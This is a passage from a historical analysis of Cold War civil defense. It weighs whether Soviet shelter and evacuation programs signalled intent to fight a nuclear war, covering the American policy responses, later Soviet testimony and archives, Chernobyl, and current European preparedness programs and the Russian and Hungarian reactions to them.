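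A dollar estimate shows what it would cost the United States to copy the Soviet program. What Soviet leaders gave up for civil defense is a better measure of how much they believed in it. The 470 million rubles came to less than 1 percent of the estimated Soviet defense budget. Even if the omitted items had tripled that sum, it would have been a modest share for a program that supposedly made a nuclear war winnable.

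### From 162 million casualties to 30 million

The counts fit Jones's view that the Soviets would have to evacuate their cities before attacking, since the shelters had room for only about a ninth of the urban population. The agencies believed Soviet leaders would not evacuate unless convinced that a nuclear attack was highly likely. The leaders might have made an evacuation less obvious by moving people in stages, for instance sending children away on the pretext of summer camp, but 92 million people could not have left the cities unnoticed.

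A reduction from 162 million casualties to 30 million is enormous, and anyone responsible for the population would want it. But both figures are outcomes of a nuclear war. A leader deciding whether to start one has to compare 30 million casualties and a wrecked economy with no war at all. Civil defense changes that decision only if he wants something badly enough to accept the smaller loss for it but not the larger one. Counting shelters cannot show whether Brezhnev or his successors wanted anything that much.

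The argument for alarm is stronger when war already looks likely. Suppose a Soviet leader has evacuated his cities and expects 30 million casualties if he strikes first, or 60 million if he waits and the United States strikes with all its forces. If he cares only about casualties, he will strike first once he thinks an American attack is more than 50 percent likely. Without civil defense, the figures might be 162 and 180 million, and he would wait until the chance reached 90 percent. The figures of 60 and 180 million are invented, and different ones could reverse the result, but they show how civil defense might make a frightened government quicker to attack. If the leader with evacuated cities thought an American attack only 5 percent likely, he would expect 3 million casualties from waiting and 30 million from striking, so he would wait. His choice depends on how likely he thinks an American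 attack is, which the agencies could not measure.

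## The American response and how Moscow read it

### The offer to negotiate

While the intelligence agencies were still counting shelters, Carter tried to get both countries to limit civil defense. On March 4, 1977, six weeks after he took office, *Letter, President Carter to Secretary Brezhnev* (Carter, 1977) listed ten subjects on which he thought quick agreement was possible. They included demilitarizing the Indian Ocean, "a limitation on civil defense measures", and restraining arms sales. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Brzezinski that the added subjects distracted from the main business, a treaty on strategic weapons.

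In *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter* (1977), Brezhnev also objected that new questions would not speed up the treaty, but he promised preliminary ideas on them. He did not mention civil defense by name. After Vance's trip to Moscow that month, Carter announced several joint study groups. In remarks reproduced by the American Presidency Project, he said one would deal with "excessive expenditures on civil defense", a phrase that fit only Soviet spending.

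By June, Soviet officials were waiting for an American agenda, but the paper Aaron circulated called American objectives "as yet undefined". According to the CIA's *Release of Unclassified Civil Defense Report*, the State Department had cited the working group as a reason to withhold the unclassified study of Soviet shelters. Moscow eventually rejected the idea of limits.

Moscow's refusal to limit civil defense is weak evidence of its intentions. An equal limit would have cut the Soviet program and left the American one almost untouched, so a cautious government had as much reason to refuse as an aggressive one. Washington also hadn't worked out what it wanted to limit or how to verify compliance.

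### A directive without a budget

Carter had also ordered a review of American policy, led by Huntington, and it reached a cabinet-level committee in August 1978. The CIA's *PRC Meeting on US and USSR Civil Defense* (1978) warned the agency's director that Huntington, who was about to leave the government, seemed to want to force a decision. Some officials, notably the Joint Chiefs, had wanted to use the intelligence on Soviet shelters selectively to justify an American program.

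*Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff* set out four possible policies. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency would probably choose to treat civil defense as a myth. The State Department and the budget office leaned toward insurance, a modest program in case deterrence failed. Most of the others backed Huntington's own preference, "equivalent survivability", under which roughly equal proportions of each country's leaders, people and economy would survive a war. Huntington expected no one to support the remaining policy, copying the Soviet program outright.

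The review estimated that 35 to 65 percent of Americans would initially survive a major exchange in the mid-1980s, or 60 to 90 percent with better evacuation plans. These ranges were wide enough to overlap, but the midpoint rose from 50 to 75 percent, or about 55 million more people. The midpoint for Soviet citizens was 85 percent. The better plans would cost $1,625 million over five years, against $700 million for the existing program, and would cut the preparation needed in a crisis from a year to one or two weeks.

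The arms control agency thought Americans did not need such plans, because in a crisis they would drive to the hills as they did on the Fourth of July. Huntington replied that once there they would need somewhere to stay, food and protection from fallout for up to 30 days.

Carter chose modest improvements to civil defense rather than trying to match Soviet programs, an approach that a National Security Council draft called "enhanced survivability." In Presidential Directive 41 (PD-41), issued on September 29, 1978, he declared civil defense part of the American strategic posture. It was meant to strengthen deterrence, make Soviet coercion in a crisis less likely, and help with natural disasters. Kennedy had justified shelters in 1961 as insurance, which is useful whatever the enemy thinks. Under PD-41, civil defense was also supposed to influence Soviet decisions. Americans alarmed by Soviet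 shelters thought those shelters had a similar purpose.

PD-41 had no completion date and provided no immediate funding. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reportedly wanted to start a seven-year program in fiscal 1980, but the administration asked for essentially no real growth. Congress approved the civil defense program's smallest budget ever, adjusted for inflation.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), formed from five agencies in 1979, owed its creation at least as much to a domestic dispute as to concern about Soviet shelters. In fiscal 1977 the White House budget office had restricted federal civil defense money to preparing for attack. State and local officials, who also had to deal with peacetime disasters, wanted a single agency to handle both.

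### Moving 140 million people

Crisis relocation predated PD-41. In 1975 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had ordered planning to begin, both to save lives if an attack looked imminent and to let the United States respond in kind if the Soviets emptied their cities to intimidate it. Relocation was also cheap. Congress had shelved a national shelter program in 1964, and civil defense officials had turned increasingly to plans for use only in a crisis.

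The planners eventually proposed to move more than 140 million people out of over 400 high-risk areas. Weinstein described computer simulations in which 13 to 26 million Americans left before anyone told them to. A full relocation would then leave 60 to 70 percent of nongovernment workers without work, and banks in the receiving areas would face heavy withdrawals. He expected many essential workers to leave with their families despite orders to stay, and some rural hosts to resent the newcomers. He still favored a modest plan, arguing that people would flee anyway and the government ought to reduce the chaos.

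### Reagan's program and the shovels

In February 1982, Reagan replaced PD-41 with a secret directive, the White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982). It called for a program that would let the population survive even a protracted war with nuclear destruction in the United States and help maintain perceptions that the strategic balance favored the United States. This text set a deadline of 1987 and a planning figure of 4 million blast shelter spaces for key industrial workers. The version Weinstein describes set a deadline of 1989 and postponed the decision on shelters. The program would cost $4.2 billion over seven years.

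A Soviet analyst who obtained the directive and read it as Team B had read Soviet manuals could have concluded that Washington meant to fight and win. In public, however, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators in March 1983 that the spending was "little more than insurance" and could not significantly reduce the horror of an all-out war. By Team B's rule, the secret directive would be the better guide to American intentions, but the budget fits Perle's description better.

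T. K. Jones, by then a deputy under secretary of defense, did the program more harm than any Soviet critic. He told Robert Scheer of the Los Angeles Times that a family could survive an attack in a pit covered with doors and a thick layer of earth. Time reported that he thought everybody would survive with "enough shovels". Truthdig's *Thomas K. Jones, Arms Negotiator Who Made the Derided ‘Enough Shovels’ Remark* adds that he warned that half the country would die without adequate protection.

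Earth does stop fallout, and Jones's 1976 calculations relied on dug shelters. But they also relied on evacuation. Without it, he expected at least 50 million Soviet deaths even if people used shelters. In his widely remembered remark, he left out evacuation and spoke of "everyone" surviving instead of giving casualty figures.

Other agencies' plans were also easy to ridicule. According to Time, the Postal Service planned to issue emergency change-of-address cards, and the Department of Agriculture planned to ration each survivor six eggs and four pounds of cereal a week.

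### What Congress paid for

Critics in Congress argued that relocation would fail and that believing in it was dangerous. The House Appropriations Committee supported more civil defense but did not believe that "the 'crisis relocation' plan will work". Senator Patrick Leahy told FEMA's director in 1982 that the director would "delude this country" into thinking it could survive a nuclear war, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1985).

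Some of the resistance came from people who were supposed to carry out the plans. Marilyn Braun, a civil defense official in Greensboro, North Carolina, spent three and a half years studying her office's files with her assistant. In April 1982 she testified before a House subcommittee, and she told residents that the local program could not protect them. Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982) reports that residents took this well, but that only a handful of her peers seemed willing to say the same.

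National opinion was less hostile. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) cites a 1982 Gallup poll in which two thirds of respondents wanted a relocation plan. In May 1984 the House voted 301 to 87 against a proposal to bar FEMA from spending anything on civil defense for nuclear war. The Heritage Foundation's budget figures show that Congress was willing to continue the program but not to pay for the expansion.

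| Fiscal year | Carter-era plan ($ million) | Reagan plan ($ million) | Congress voted ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 146 | | 94.5 |
| 1981 | 180 | | 108 |
| 1982 | 243 | | 133 |
| 1983 | 283 | 252 | 148 |
| 1984 | 293 | 310 | 169 |
| 1985 | 393 | 355 | 190 |

Over the years shown, Congress approved about 55 percent of the funding each plan called for. The sum for 1985 was about 80 cents per American. Reagan's plan also deferred $2.4 billion of its $4.2 billion to 1988 and 1989.

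Most of the civil defense money went into plans, planners, surveys and communications. Mass-produced blast shelters were still only a proposal in 1984, when the Heritage Foundation recommended a steel model costing about $200 per person protected. At that price, the 4 million spaces in Reagan's directive would have cost $800 million, more than four times the 1985 appropriation.

FEMA tried to win over Congress by presenting its 1984 request as preparation for every kind of emergency, from tornadoes to nuclear attack. Two House subcommittee chairmen thought little had changed except the wording. The Senate Armed Services Committee warned the agency not to spend the money in ways that were incompatible with preparing for attack. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), FEMA's 1986 proposal included radiation-protection plans for 500 cities, inspections of some 60,000 shelters, and protection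 for ten radio transmitters. In February 1987, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 259* (1987) confirmed the all-hazards approach, provided that it also contributed to preparedness for attack.

### Would matching the Soviets have made war less likely?

The Heritage Foundation argued that unequal protection was the real danger. If Soviet leaders could kill far more Americans than the United States could kill Soviet citizens, an American president might be afraid to retaliate, and Soviet leaders might be tempted to exploit that fear. The Foundation argued that comparable protection would remove the temptation. Huntington's review added that NATO allies and Japan might lose confidence in American guarantees if American losses would be much heavier than Soviet ones.

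A Soviet leader who could tolerate 30 million casualties would have faced the same number whether or not Americans had shelters. Matching Soviet civil defense could have restrained him only by making an American president more willing to retaliate or to hold out in a crisis. That is possible, but Americans feared that shelters would have the same effect on Soviet leaders. The belief that protection makes Moscow bolder and Washington merely steadier depends on a judgment about the two governments rather than on anything about the shelters themselves.

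Opponents of matching the Soviet program thought civil defense would make war look survivable and so encourage leaders to take risks. They also expected the other side to offset it by retargeting or adding weapons. In the middle estimate of Huntington's review, 50 percent of Americans would survive if they stayed in place and 75 percent if they evacuated, but only 60 percent if the Soviets aimed at the evacuees. By this rough measure, retargeting would cancel 15 of the 25 percentage points gained, or about 33 million people. It would also require the Soviets to divert warheads from other targets or build more. The Heritage Foundation doubted that they would do so, since Soviet doctrine emphasized destroying American weapons over killing civilians.

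Unlike permanent shelters, evacuation would also leave people most exposed while they were on the road. The review estimated that an American attack halfway through a Soviet evacuation would kill 30 million more people than one after it was complete. If both countries relied on evacuation, each would therefore have reason to start early in a crisis. Schlesinger's plan to answer a Soviet evacuation with an American one could have exposed both populations at once. Similar basement shelters in both countries might have been stabilizing, but Congress was funding evacuation plans.

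### What Soviet writers said about American shelters

Around 1961, when Americans were briefly enthusiastic about shelters, the *Pravda* columnist S. Vishnevsky called the people who built them "moles" who suffered from class blindness and could not see that hiding underground was senseless. *Time* pointed out that the Soviet Union had been working on its own shelters for more than a decade.

Colonel General O. Tolstikov gave Soviet readers a more considered criticism in 1964, in a text filed in translation with *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union*. He argued that civil defense is stronger where citizens are politically united. He said that American leaders had terrified their people with the horrors of nuclear war, and that the Cuban missile crisis had exposed the "complete inability" of American civil defense to do its job. Tolstikov was mocking American society rather than objecting to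 shelters, and the program he described was too weak to give Moscow much to fear.

In November 1978, soon after Carter's new policy became public, Radio Moscow told English-speaking listeners that their only real safety lay in friendship with the Soviet Union, "not bomb shelters", and told Chinese listeners that their tunnels could not save them even from heavy conventional bombing. Yet in May the journal *Voyennyye Znaniya* had assured Soviet readers that there would always be a defense against any weapon. Soviet propagandists evidently fitted their message to the audience, so the broadcasts are poor evidence of what officials thought of the American program.

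Brezhnev's confidential letter of March 1977 is somewhat better evidence. He named several things about American power that worried him, including cruise missiles, nuclear forces based near Soviet territory and the nuclear weapons of NATO allies, but he did not mention American civil defense. But he was writing before PD-41, when the United States had very little civil defense.

Soviet officials had more reason for suspicion in the 1980s, when Reagan combined relocation planning with a missile buildup. Some Americans themselves charged that the program was meant to make nuclear war plans "credible to the Soviets and acceptable to Americans". If Soviet leaders believed this, it did not noticeably change their own civil defense. American intelligence saw no new Soviet initiative after relations worsened in 1980, and the share of city dwellers with shelter space hardly changed.

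### Rivalry or domestic politics

The Soviet and American civil defense programs mostly moved in opposite directions. If each had been driving the other, they should have grown together, perhaps with a delay. Soviet shelter building accelerated in the late 1960s, while American appropriations fell from $105.2 million to $60.5 million over the Johnson years. Soviet building leveled off in the mid-1970s, just as the Americans took up crisis relocation.

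The Soviet example affected what American officials said and planned. It was one of Schlesinger's two reasons for relocation and most of Huntington's case for PD-41. It had much less effect on spending. For fiscal 1977, with the alarm near its height, Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor, recommended $124 million for civil defense. The budget office cut the request to $76 million, and Congress voted $87 million, a decrease after inflation.

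*Armageddon Insurance*, Geist's comparative history based on archives in both countries, traces the superpowers' nuclear policies to power struggles among institutions pursuing their own narrow interests. This fits the American record well, since the Joint Chiefs wanted an argument for a program, the budget office wanted savings, and local officials wanted help with disasters. Superpower rivalry is harder to rule out on the Soviet side, because Soviet planners had thousands of American warheads to worry about. But if they were reacting to the United States, it was probably to those warheads and not to American shelters.

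## What Soviet testimony and archives later showed

As the Cold War ended, Americans could ask Soviet officers about beliefs that intelligence agencies had tried to infer from shelter counts. John Hines, a former army officer who had spent about nine years among American defense analysts, questioned them in Moscow from about 1990 to 1994. His doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), compared their answers with American assessments of the time. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) collected the interview records for the Pentagon.

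### Who talked, and how far to trust them

The thesis includes interviews with 22 Soviet officers, analysts and officials. Among them were Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff; General Andrian Danilevich, who led the team that wrote its main reference work on strategy; Vitalii Tsygichko, who modeled war in Europe for military intelligence; and Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the country's leading missile research institute for 30 years. None of the 22 had headed civil defense, so the testimony about shelters comes mostly from people who worked on missiles and war plans.

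Hines put the same questions to people from rival institutions, interviewed them separately when he could, and went back to the best informed several times. But they were recalling events up to 25 years old. Some disliked tape recorders, so part of the record is notes or summaries Hines wrote afterwards. He could not check their accounts against the files, because Defense Ministry documents from after 1963 were almost entirely closed to him. The men also had little reason to tell an American that they had once hoped to win a nuclear war.

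Hines was not neutral either. In the early 1980s he had argued inside the government that the Soviets hoped to keep any war in Europe conventional, and the interviews largely supported him. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, doubted its claim that arms manufacturers had largely determined the size of Soviet missile forces, according to Burr and Savranskaya (2009) in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

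### Eighty million dead

In June 1968, Mozzhorin told a Defense Ministry council that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war, whether it struck first or second. He was presenting his institute's models, and Grechko, the defense minister, was in the room.

In the early 1970s, the General Staff held three exercises on the consequences of an American first strike. Brezhnev, Kosygin and Grechko attended the last one, in 1972. According to Danilevich's account, recorded by Hines and colleagues, the leaders heard that an attack using 70 percent of the American strategic arsenal would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industrial capacity. It would also reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength and leave lethal radiation across the European part of the country.

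Brezhnev then had to press a button as part of the exercise, which included launches of missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich, who was standing nearby, said that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was really only an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders took part in no more nuclear exercises through 1990 and never again asked seriously about nuclear strategy.

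The story depends on one witness speaking 20 years later. If it is accurate, it is much better evidence of Brezhnev's beliefs than anything in the manuals, and it suggests that he did not regard nuclear war as a usable option. It is weaker evidence of his view of civil defense. Because the scenario was an American first strike, the Soviet planners probably assumed that most people were still in the cities. Boeing estimated 70 to 105 million deaths if the population neither evacuated nor took shelter, so the planners and T. K. Jones roughly agreed about that case. American analysts disagreed about how many people an evacuation would save, and the 1972 figures do not show what Brezhnev thought about that.

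The General Staff never circulated Danilevich's summary of the study, which his superiors considered too damaging to morale. In later models, analysts assumed that some American warheads would fail or miss and that fewer would burst on the ground. For example, if a fifth of the warheads failed and a fifth of the rest missed, 64 percent would hit their targets. If deaths fell in proportion, 80 million would become about 51 million. Danilevich did not say how large the real adjustments were, but he said they made nuclear war look more acceptable. A reassuring Soviet casualty estimate from the later 1970s may therefore reflect changed assumptions rather than better civil defense.

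Tsygichko also said that senior officers suppressed research by classifying the findings very highly and keeping them from field commanders, who trained with scenarios in which nuclear weapons seemed manageable. He had a grievance, because he had left the army believing that his superiors were ignoring his department's best work, but Danilevich's account of his own study supports Tsygichko's claim. Some of the confident military writing that worried Americans may have come from officers who had never seen the General Staff's calculations.

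Danilevich said that planners had at one time thought they could win by striking the Americans first and then using their general superiority, and that until the early 1980s they accepted that survival was possible. Burr and Savranskaya go further than this testimony when they write that nobody in the leadership believed survival was possible. Akhromeev said that neither side would win in practical terms. According to Tsygichko, the General Staff had no working definition of victory, though its officers hoped that some "pockets" of civilization would survive inside the Soviet Union.

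### Plans to strike first

Some of the testimony supports Team B's claim that the Soviets would be ready to strike first if war seemed imminent. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was preemption, or attacking an enemy that is about to attack. Danilevich said the main fear had been striking too late.

Both men attributed the preference to Soviet weakness. Early missiles took hours to fuel and arm, so an American attack could have destroyed them on the ground. Even later, according to Surikov, knowledgeable leaders doubted that enough of their missiles and communications would survive an attack for them to respond. By the early 1980s the Soviets were relying more on launching their missiles while American ones were still in flight.

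Soviet plans for preemption did not imply permission to carry them out. Danilevich said that the political leaders never discussed launching a first strike, and other Soviet witnesses recalled that Kosygin forbade even discussing preemption. American war plans also had a preemptive option, for use on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack. Such an option is therefore weak evidence that a government wants war, though it makes a crisis more dangerous when both sides have one.

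There is better evidence on the separate question of whether a Soviet first strike could have worked, because it includes technical records. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, used newly available Soviet documents to show that American intelligence had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. The missile force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and the data strongly suggest that the Soviet Union never tried to acquire that capability.

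Nitze's scenario depended on accurate Soviet missiles. If they were less accurate than Americans believed, more American weapons would have survived to hit Soviet territory, and shelters and evacuation would have had to protect people from a heavier attack. Podvig's findings therefore weaken the case for alarm about Soviet civil defense as well as about Soviet missiles. They are less informative about what Grechko would have advised in a crisis, since a frightened general might recommend a preemptive strike even if he expected it to go badly.

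### What the officers thought the shelters were for

Tsygichko's testimony on civil defense is the most favorable to the alarmed side. He said the Soviet Union had stored food and built shelters in the hope that life could begin again after a nuclear exchange. The high command spent enormous sums on this, even though scientists had warned that fallout would kill whatever survived the attack. He concluded that the political leadership was prepared to enter a nuclear war under certain circumstances.

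Hines, by contrast, thought the same shelters reflected pessimism about preemption, because a government that expected to disarm the United States would have had less need to shelter from an attack. He also attributed the bunkers to the "vain hope" of Politburo members that they could preserve their own lives and power.

Tsygichko's conclusion is less alarming than it first appears, because a government can be prepared to enter a war under certain circumstances, such as an enemy attack, without wanting one. The American government was prepared in that sense too. But his testimony is evidence against the view that the program was only for show. The military leaders put real resources into it while suppressing studies that suggested it could not save the country. They may have believed in it or been unwilling to give up.

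The bunkers were real, and the most elaborate ones might have kept some leaders alive, but there is indirect evidence that the Soviets did not rely on them completely. Designers worked on an automatic launch mechanism called Dead Hand, which would have fired the missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions after the leaders had been killed or cut off. The witnesses disagreed about whether the military ever put it into service, but its designers were planning for the possibility that the leadership would not survive.

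Danilevich's recollections may also help explain why American intelligence saw no new civil defense effort after relations worsened in 1980. He remembered great tension, especially in 1983, but said nobody in the General Staff expected an imminent nuclear strike. The staff thought war was becoming more likely, but also that any war was more likely to stay conventional.

### The program in its own files

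Edward Geist studied Soviet civil defense through documents that Hines had been unable to see. His first archival article on the subject, introduced in Sovietologist's *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense* (2012), covers shelters up to 1962 and dates Soviet civil defense planning for nuclear war to 1953. Like the Moscow bunkers, the planning began too early to have been part of a scheme to win a missile war.

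Geist also used archives in Ukraine for his later book. According to Michael Fischer's review in *Strategic Visions*, American and Soviet officials saw their own civil defense programs as failures. Inefficient and poorly informed policy held back the Soviet program, and Geist judged both programs wholly inadequate. Air defenses on both sides sometimes mistook ordinary aircraft for attackers and set off air-raid warnings.

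Civil defense officials had an interest in describing their programs as inadequate, since this helped them ask for money. Some Soviet documents also remain closed. But the alarmed reading depends on Soviet leaders having had confidence in civil defense, and it is weaker if the people running the program lacked that confidence.

The institutional struggles that Geist described sometimes produced civil defense policies that directly contradicted a government's own doctrine or military plans. If so, an analyst could easily have gone wrong by inferring Soviet strategy from the civil defense program, which Team B called an "unmistakable clue" to Soviet doctrine. Hines's witnesses described missile production in similar terms. One factory director asked Dmitrii Ustinov, Grechko's successor, to take a few dozen more missiles. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, the director replied, "how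 will we feed the workers?" Ustinov took the missiles, although the army did not need them.

Geist also disputes that either government held back from embracing civil defense because its leaders knew nuclear war would be suicidal. Many Americans had assumed that leaders who knew this would not bother with civil defense. Geist finds little historical evidence for the strategic arguments against it, and he adds that only a nuclear war could have shown for certain whether it worked.

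### Chernobyl

Soviet civil defense came closest to a real test on April 26, 1986, two months after the American agencies finished their last update. A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and released radioactive material over the surrounding area. Soviet civil defense had trained for decades to warn people about radiation and move them away from it.

According to *Political Fallout* (2017), Geist's study of the response to the Chernobyl accident, the civil defense organization wanted to inform the public and get people out of danger promptly, but the Communist Party and the KGB, the security service, had other concerns. The authorities did not begin evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the plant, until the afternoon of the day after the accident.

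All the casualty models, including the Boeing and CIA calculations of how many lives a week of evacuation would save, rest on the assumption that someone would order the evacuation in time. Chernobyl calls that assumption into question, because civil defense officers could recommend an evacuation but more powerful institutions could delay it. In a nuclear crisis, the leaders would also have had the reasons for waiting that the Office of Technology Assessment listed.

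Chernobyl is a limited guide to how an evacuation before a war would have gone. The accident embarrassed the state, which gave officials a reason for secrecy that an American attack would not have given them. It also came without warning, whereas an evacuation before a war would have followed days or weeks of tension. The accident is therefore better evidence of who controlled the decision to evacuate than of how many people the Soviets could have moved.

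Danilevich said that the General Staff began to consider the effects of destroyed nuclear and chemical plants only after Chernobyl. For most of the Cold War, then, its planners had left out a hazard that could have contaminated the areas where evacuees would have sheltered.

### How each side misread the other's protection

Hines blamed American errors partly on the assumption that the Soviet leadership had a single view. Americans took statements by men such as Grechko, whom Gouré had quoted on the need for a reliable home front, as policy. But at a meeting near Yalta in 1969, Brezhnev's Defense Council overruled Grechko and accepted the case for missiles that could survive an attack and then retaliate. Grechko regarded spending on survivability as defeatism and wanted more missiles for a preemptive strike. When an official came to his country house for his signature, he left through the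 back door, which delayed the decision.

In that dispute, the Soviet leader most attracted to striking first opposed protecting the missiles, and the advocates of protection wanted to be able to retaliate. Many American analysts nevertheless took the hardened silos and command posts that followed as signs of a plan to fight and win, clearly mistaking preparations to retaliate for preparations to attack. The dispute was over missile silos, which Jervis classed as purely defensive, so it does not settle the purpose of city shelters.

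Soviet analysts mistakenly concluded that the United States must intend to fire its silo-based missiles first. Satellite photographs showed that the silos had relatively little protection and stood close together, so the analysts reasoned that the missiles would not survive an attack. Americans, for their part, had taken Soviet protection as a sign of aggression. In both countries, analysts who already expected an attack could find support for that view in whatever the other side built.

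Soviets were also suspicious of American civil preparedness. In April 1991 Vitalii Shlykov, a Russian defense official, told Hines about a deputy Soviet defense minister who claimed that the United States could produce 50,000 tanks and 50 missile submarines a year within months of mobilizing, under a plan supposedly run by FEMA. Shlykov said that most Soviets really believed this. At the time, FEMA had spent years struggling to get Congress to pay for evacuation plans.

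Hines identified other sources of error that apply to the reading of Soviet texts:

- Some analysts supported claims about current doctrine with statements that were 20 years old, although Soviet strategy had changed a great deal.
- The American term "war-fighting" had no Russian equivalent. Some translators used it for the ordinary Russian word for war, which made routine military writing look like a special doctrine.
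- Americans compared what Soviet generals wrote about fighting with what American political scientists wrote about preventing war. American military plans for fighting were secret.
- Soviet scientists calculated that a given blast would kill more people than American scientists did, so Soviet planners expected heavier losses than Americans realized.

Skeptics made mistakes too. Hines found that a few American assessments had wrongly claimed the Soviets accepted parity and mutual assured destruction. Soviet leaders understood deterrence, but they did not want to leave their own country vulnerable and tried to limit the damage it would suffer in a war. On that point Pipes and Team B were closer to the truth than Garthoff, who thought Soviet leaders had accepted mutual vulnerability.

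### Which alarmed claims held up

Those who raised the alarm were mostly right that the program was large. It had leadership bunkers and a substantial staff, and military leaders spent heavily on shelters and reserves. The boldest claims about shelter space, such as Gouré's, did not hold up. Geist's account of officials who thought the program was failing suggests that it was not well run.

Later evidence gives less support to claims that civil defense could hold losses to a level Soviet leaders would accept. The 1968 study found no way to win, and the 1972 exercise horrified the leaders who would have had to judge what losses were acceptable. Chernobyl gave reason to doubt that the authorities would order an evacuation promptly. This evidence undermines the idea that Brezhnev could have counted on completing an evacuation, but it does not prove that a completed one would have saved few lives.

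Those alarmed by Soviet civil defense were right that Soviet officers planned to fight a nuclear war, that some of them hoped to survive it, and that they might have struck first if they thought an American attack was coming. The testimony gives little support to the claim that Soviet leaders wanted such a war or would start one because they had shelters. Tsygichko came closest to supporting it, but even he spoke only of "certain circumstances." The State Department's description of the program as a prudent hedge fits the evidence better, although the high command was not entirely prudent, since it suppressed its own studies of what a war would do.

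This judgment could still change, because the interviews are incomplete evidence of the Politburo's private views and Soviet files that might show how its members discussed civil defense remain closed. A record of Brezhnev or Ustinov arguing that shelters made it safe to take risks in a crisis would strongly support the alarmed side. Neither Hines's interviews nor Geist's archival research has produced such a record.

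## Recent civil preparedness programs in Europe, Taiwan and China

Since 2023, Russian officials, a Hungarian minister, China's defense ministry and American analysts have each linked another government's protective program to war. Outsiders have to judge today's preparedness programs from published plans and public statements, because nobody can yet question the officials behind them as Hines questioned Soviet officers.

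There are three possible explanations for such a statement. The speaker may sincerely believe that the other government is planning to attack. The statement may be propaganda, which the speaker may or may not believe. Or the speaker may have correctly noticed that the other government thinks war is possible, which doesn't mean it plans to start one. It is often impossible to tell which from the wording, because "preparing for war" describes both a country that stores water in case it is bombed and a country that is about to invade.

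### Nordic brochures and a Finnish exercise

In November 2024 the Swedish government began sending a brochure called *If Crisis or War Comes* to all five million households. It was the fifth version of a text first published during World War II. The agency that wrote it said the new version would place "greater emphasis on preparing for war", according to The London Economic. A passage quoted by the Kyiv Independent states that Sweden will never give up if another country attacks it, and that any report that resistance has ended is false.

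Finland updated its guide the same day. ABC News' *NATO's newest members update their civil preparedness guides for risk of war* noted that none of the Nordic guides mentioned Russia by name. But Pål Jonson, Sweden's defense minister, called Russia a "principal threat to Sweden" and said nobody could exclude an attack, according to the American magazine Responsible Statecraft.

Russian outlets were still covering these programs in the autumn of 2026. In *Шведские власти разослали населению памятки о подготовке к войне*, Safonov (2026) reported in a Moscow newspaper that Sweden had sent its people leaflets on preparing for war, which advised them to keep a week's food and a battery radio. Lenta.ru's *Страны Северной и Восточной Европы начали готовить население к войне* (2026) ("Northern and eastern European countries have begun preparing their populations for war") retold a report from the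 French newspaper *Le Monde*. Neither headline should be counted as an accusation, since the Swedish agency had used nearly the same words.

In an interview reported in *Захарова* (Belkin, 2026), Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that Western Europeans were being readied for apocalyptic scenarios as a possible course of events. She compared this to the way Ukraine had, in her view, stirred up hatred of Russia. Her description of the preparations is fair, because Nordic governments do tell their citizens that war is possible. But her comparison with Ukraine is a claim about motive, which the brochures do not support.

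The largest recent drill took place in the Finnish city of Kuopio in September 2026. ABC News' *Finland runs Europe's largest civil defense exercise since WWII* (2026) describes more than 2,000 participants rehearsing for cyberattacks on power and water and the threat of Russian missiles. Hundreds of them slept in a rock shelter that normally serves as a sports hall. Asko Muhonen, the retired colonel who organized the exercise, had learned from Ukraine that people may have only minutes to take cover, so he wanted shelters nearby, even if they could not withstand a nuclear attack. Such shelters are most useful to a country that is attacked without warning.

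Boeing had considered Swedish civil defense harmless because Sweden lacked powerful weapons. Sweden and Finland now belong to NATO, which has such weapons, so a Russian analyst could still object that this reasoning no longer applies. But Swedish and Finnish shelters do not protect Washington, London or Paris from Russian retaliation, so they do little to make a NATO attack on Russia safer for the governments that own those weapons.

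Finns also had difficulty interpreting ambiguous evidence. Engineers at a regional electricity company found at least ten stickers on especially vulnerable parts of the network, and people reported drones over the power lines. The company's chief executive, Juha Räsänen, warned of the damage an explosion at one of these points could do. Finland's security service investigated a range of reports and found nothing of concern. It said people had become more vigilant since 2022 and were reporting things like reflective stickers left over from land surveys.

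The Nordic governments continued their preparedness programs despite Moscow's complaints. Sweden sent out more leaflets, and in October 2026 Finland was planning brochures in Finnish, Swedish and the Sami languages.

### The European Union's 72 hours

The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), published on March 26, contains 30 key actions, including the now-famous guidelines to help people manage without outside help for at least 72 hours. The Commission gave many reasons for the strategy, including Russia's war in Ukraine, sabotage and cyberattacks, but also pandemics, floods and forest fires. Some Western coverage was dramatic. Fortune's *The European Union just issued a dire warning* (2025) was an Associated Press report under a headline calling for 450 million people to stockpile supplies.

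Two days after the strategy appeared, TASS, the Russian state news agency, published *Hungary wants explanation from Brussels about preparations for war with Russia*. In it, Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, asked why Europeans should need a survival kit in the 21st century. "There's only one explanation: Brussels is preparing for war," he said. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had said much the same.

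Szijjártó's argument depended on the premise that Russia threatened no member of the EU or NATO. Even if that were true, a cautious government would have reasons other than war to advise people to store water. Räsänen, who also recommended 72 hours of self-sufficiency, considered snow and storms the biggest threat to the power supply in his part of Finland. A month after Szijjártó spoke, a blackout left most of Spain and Portugal without electricity for hours.

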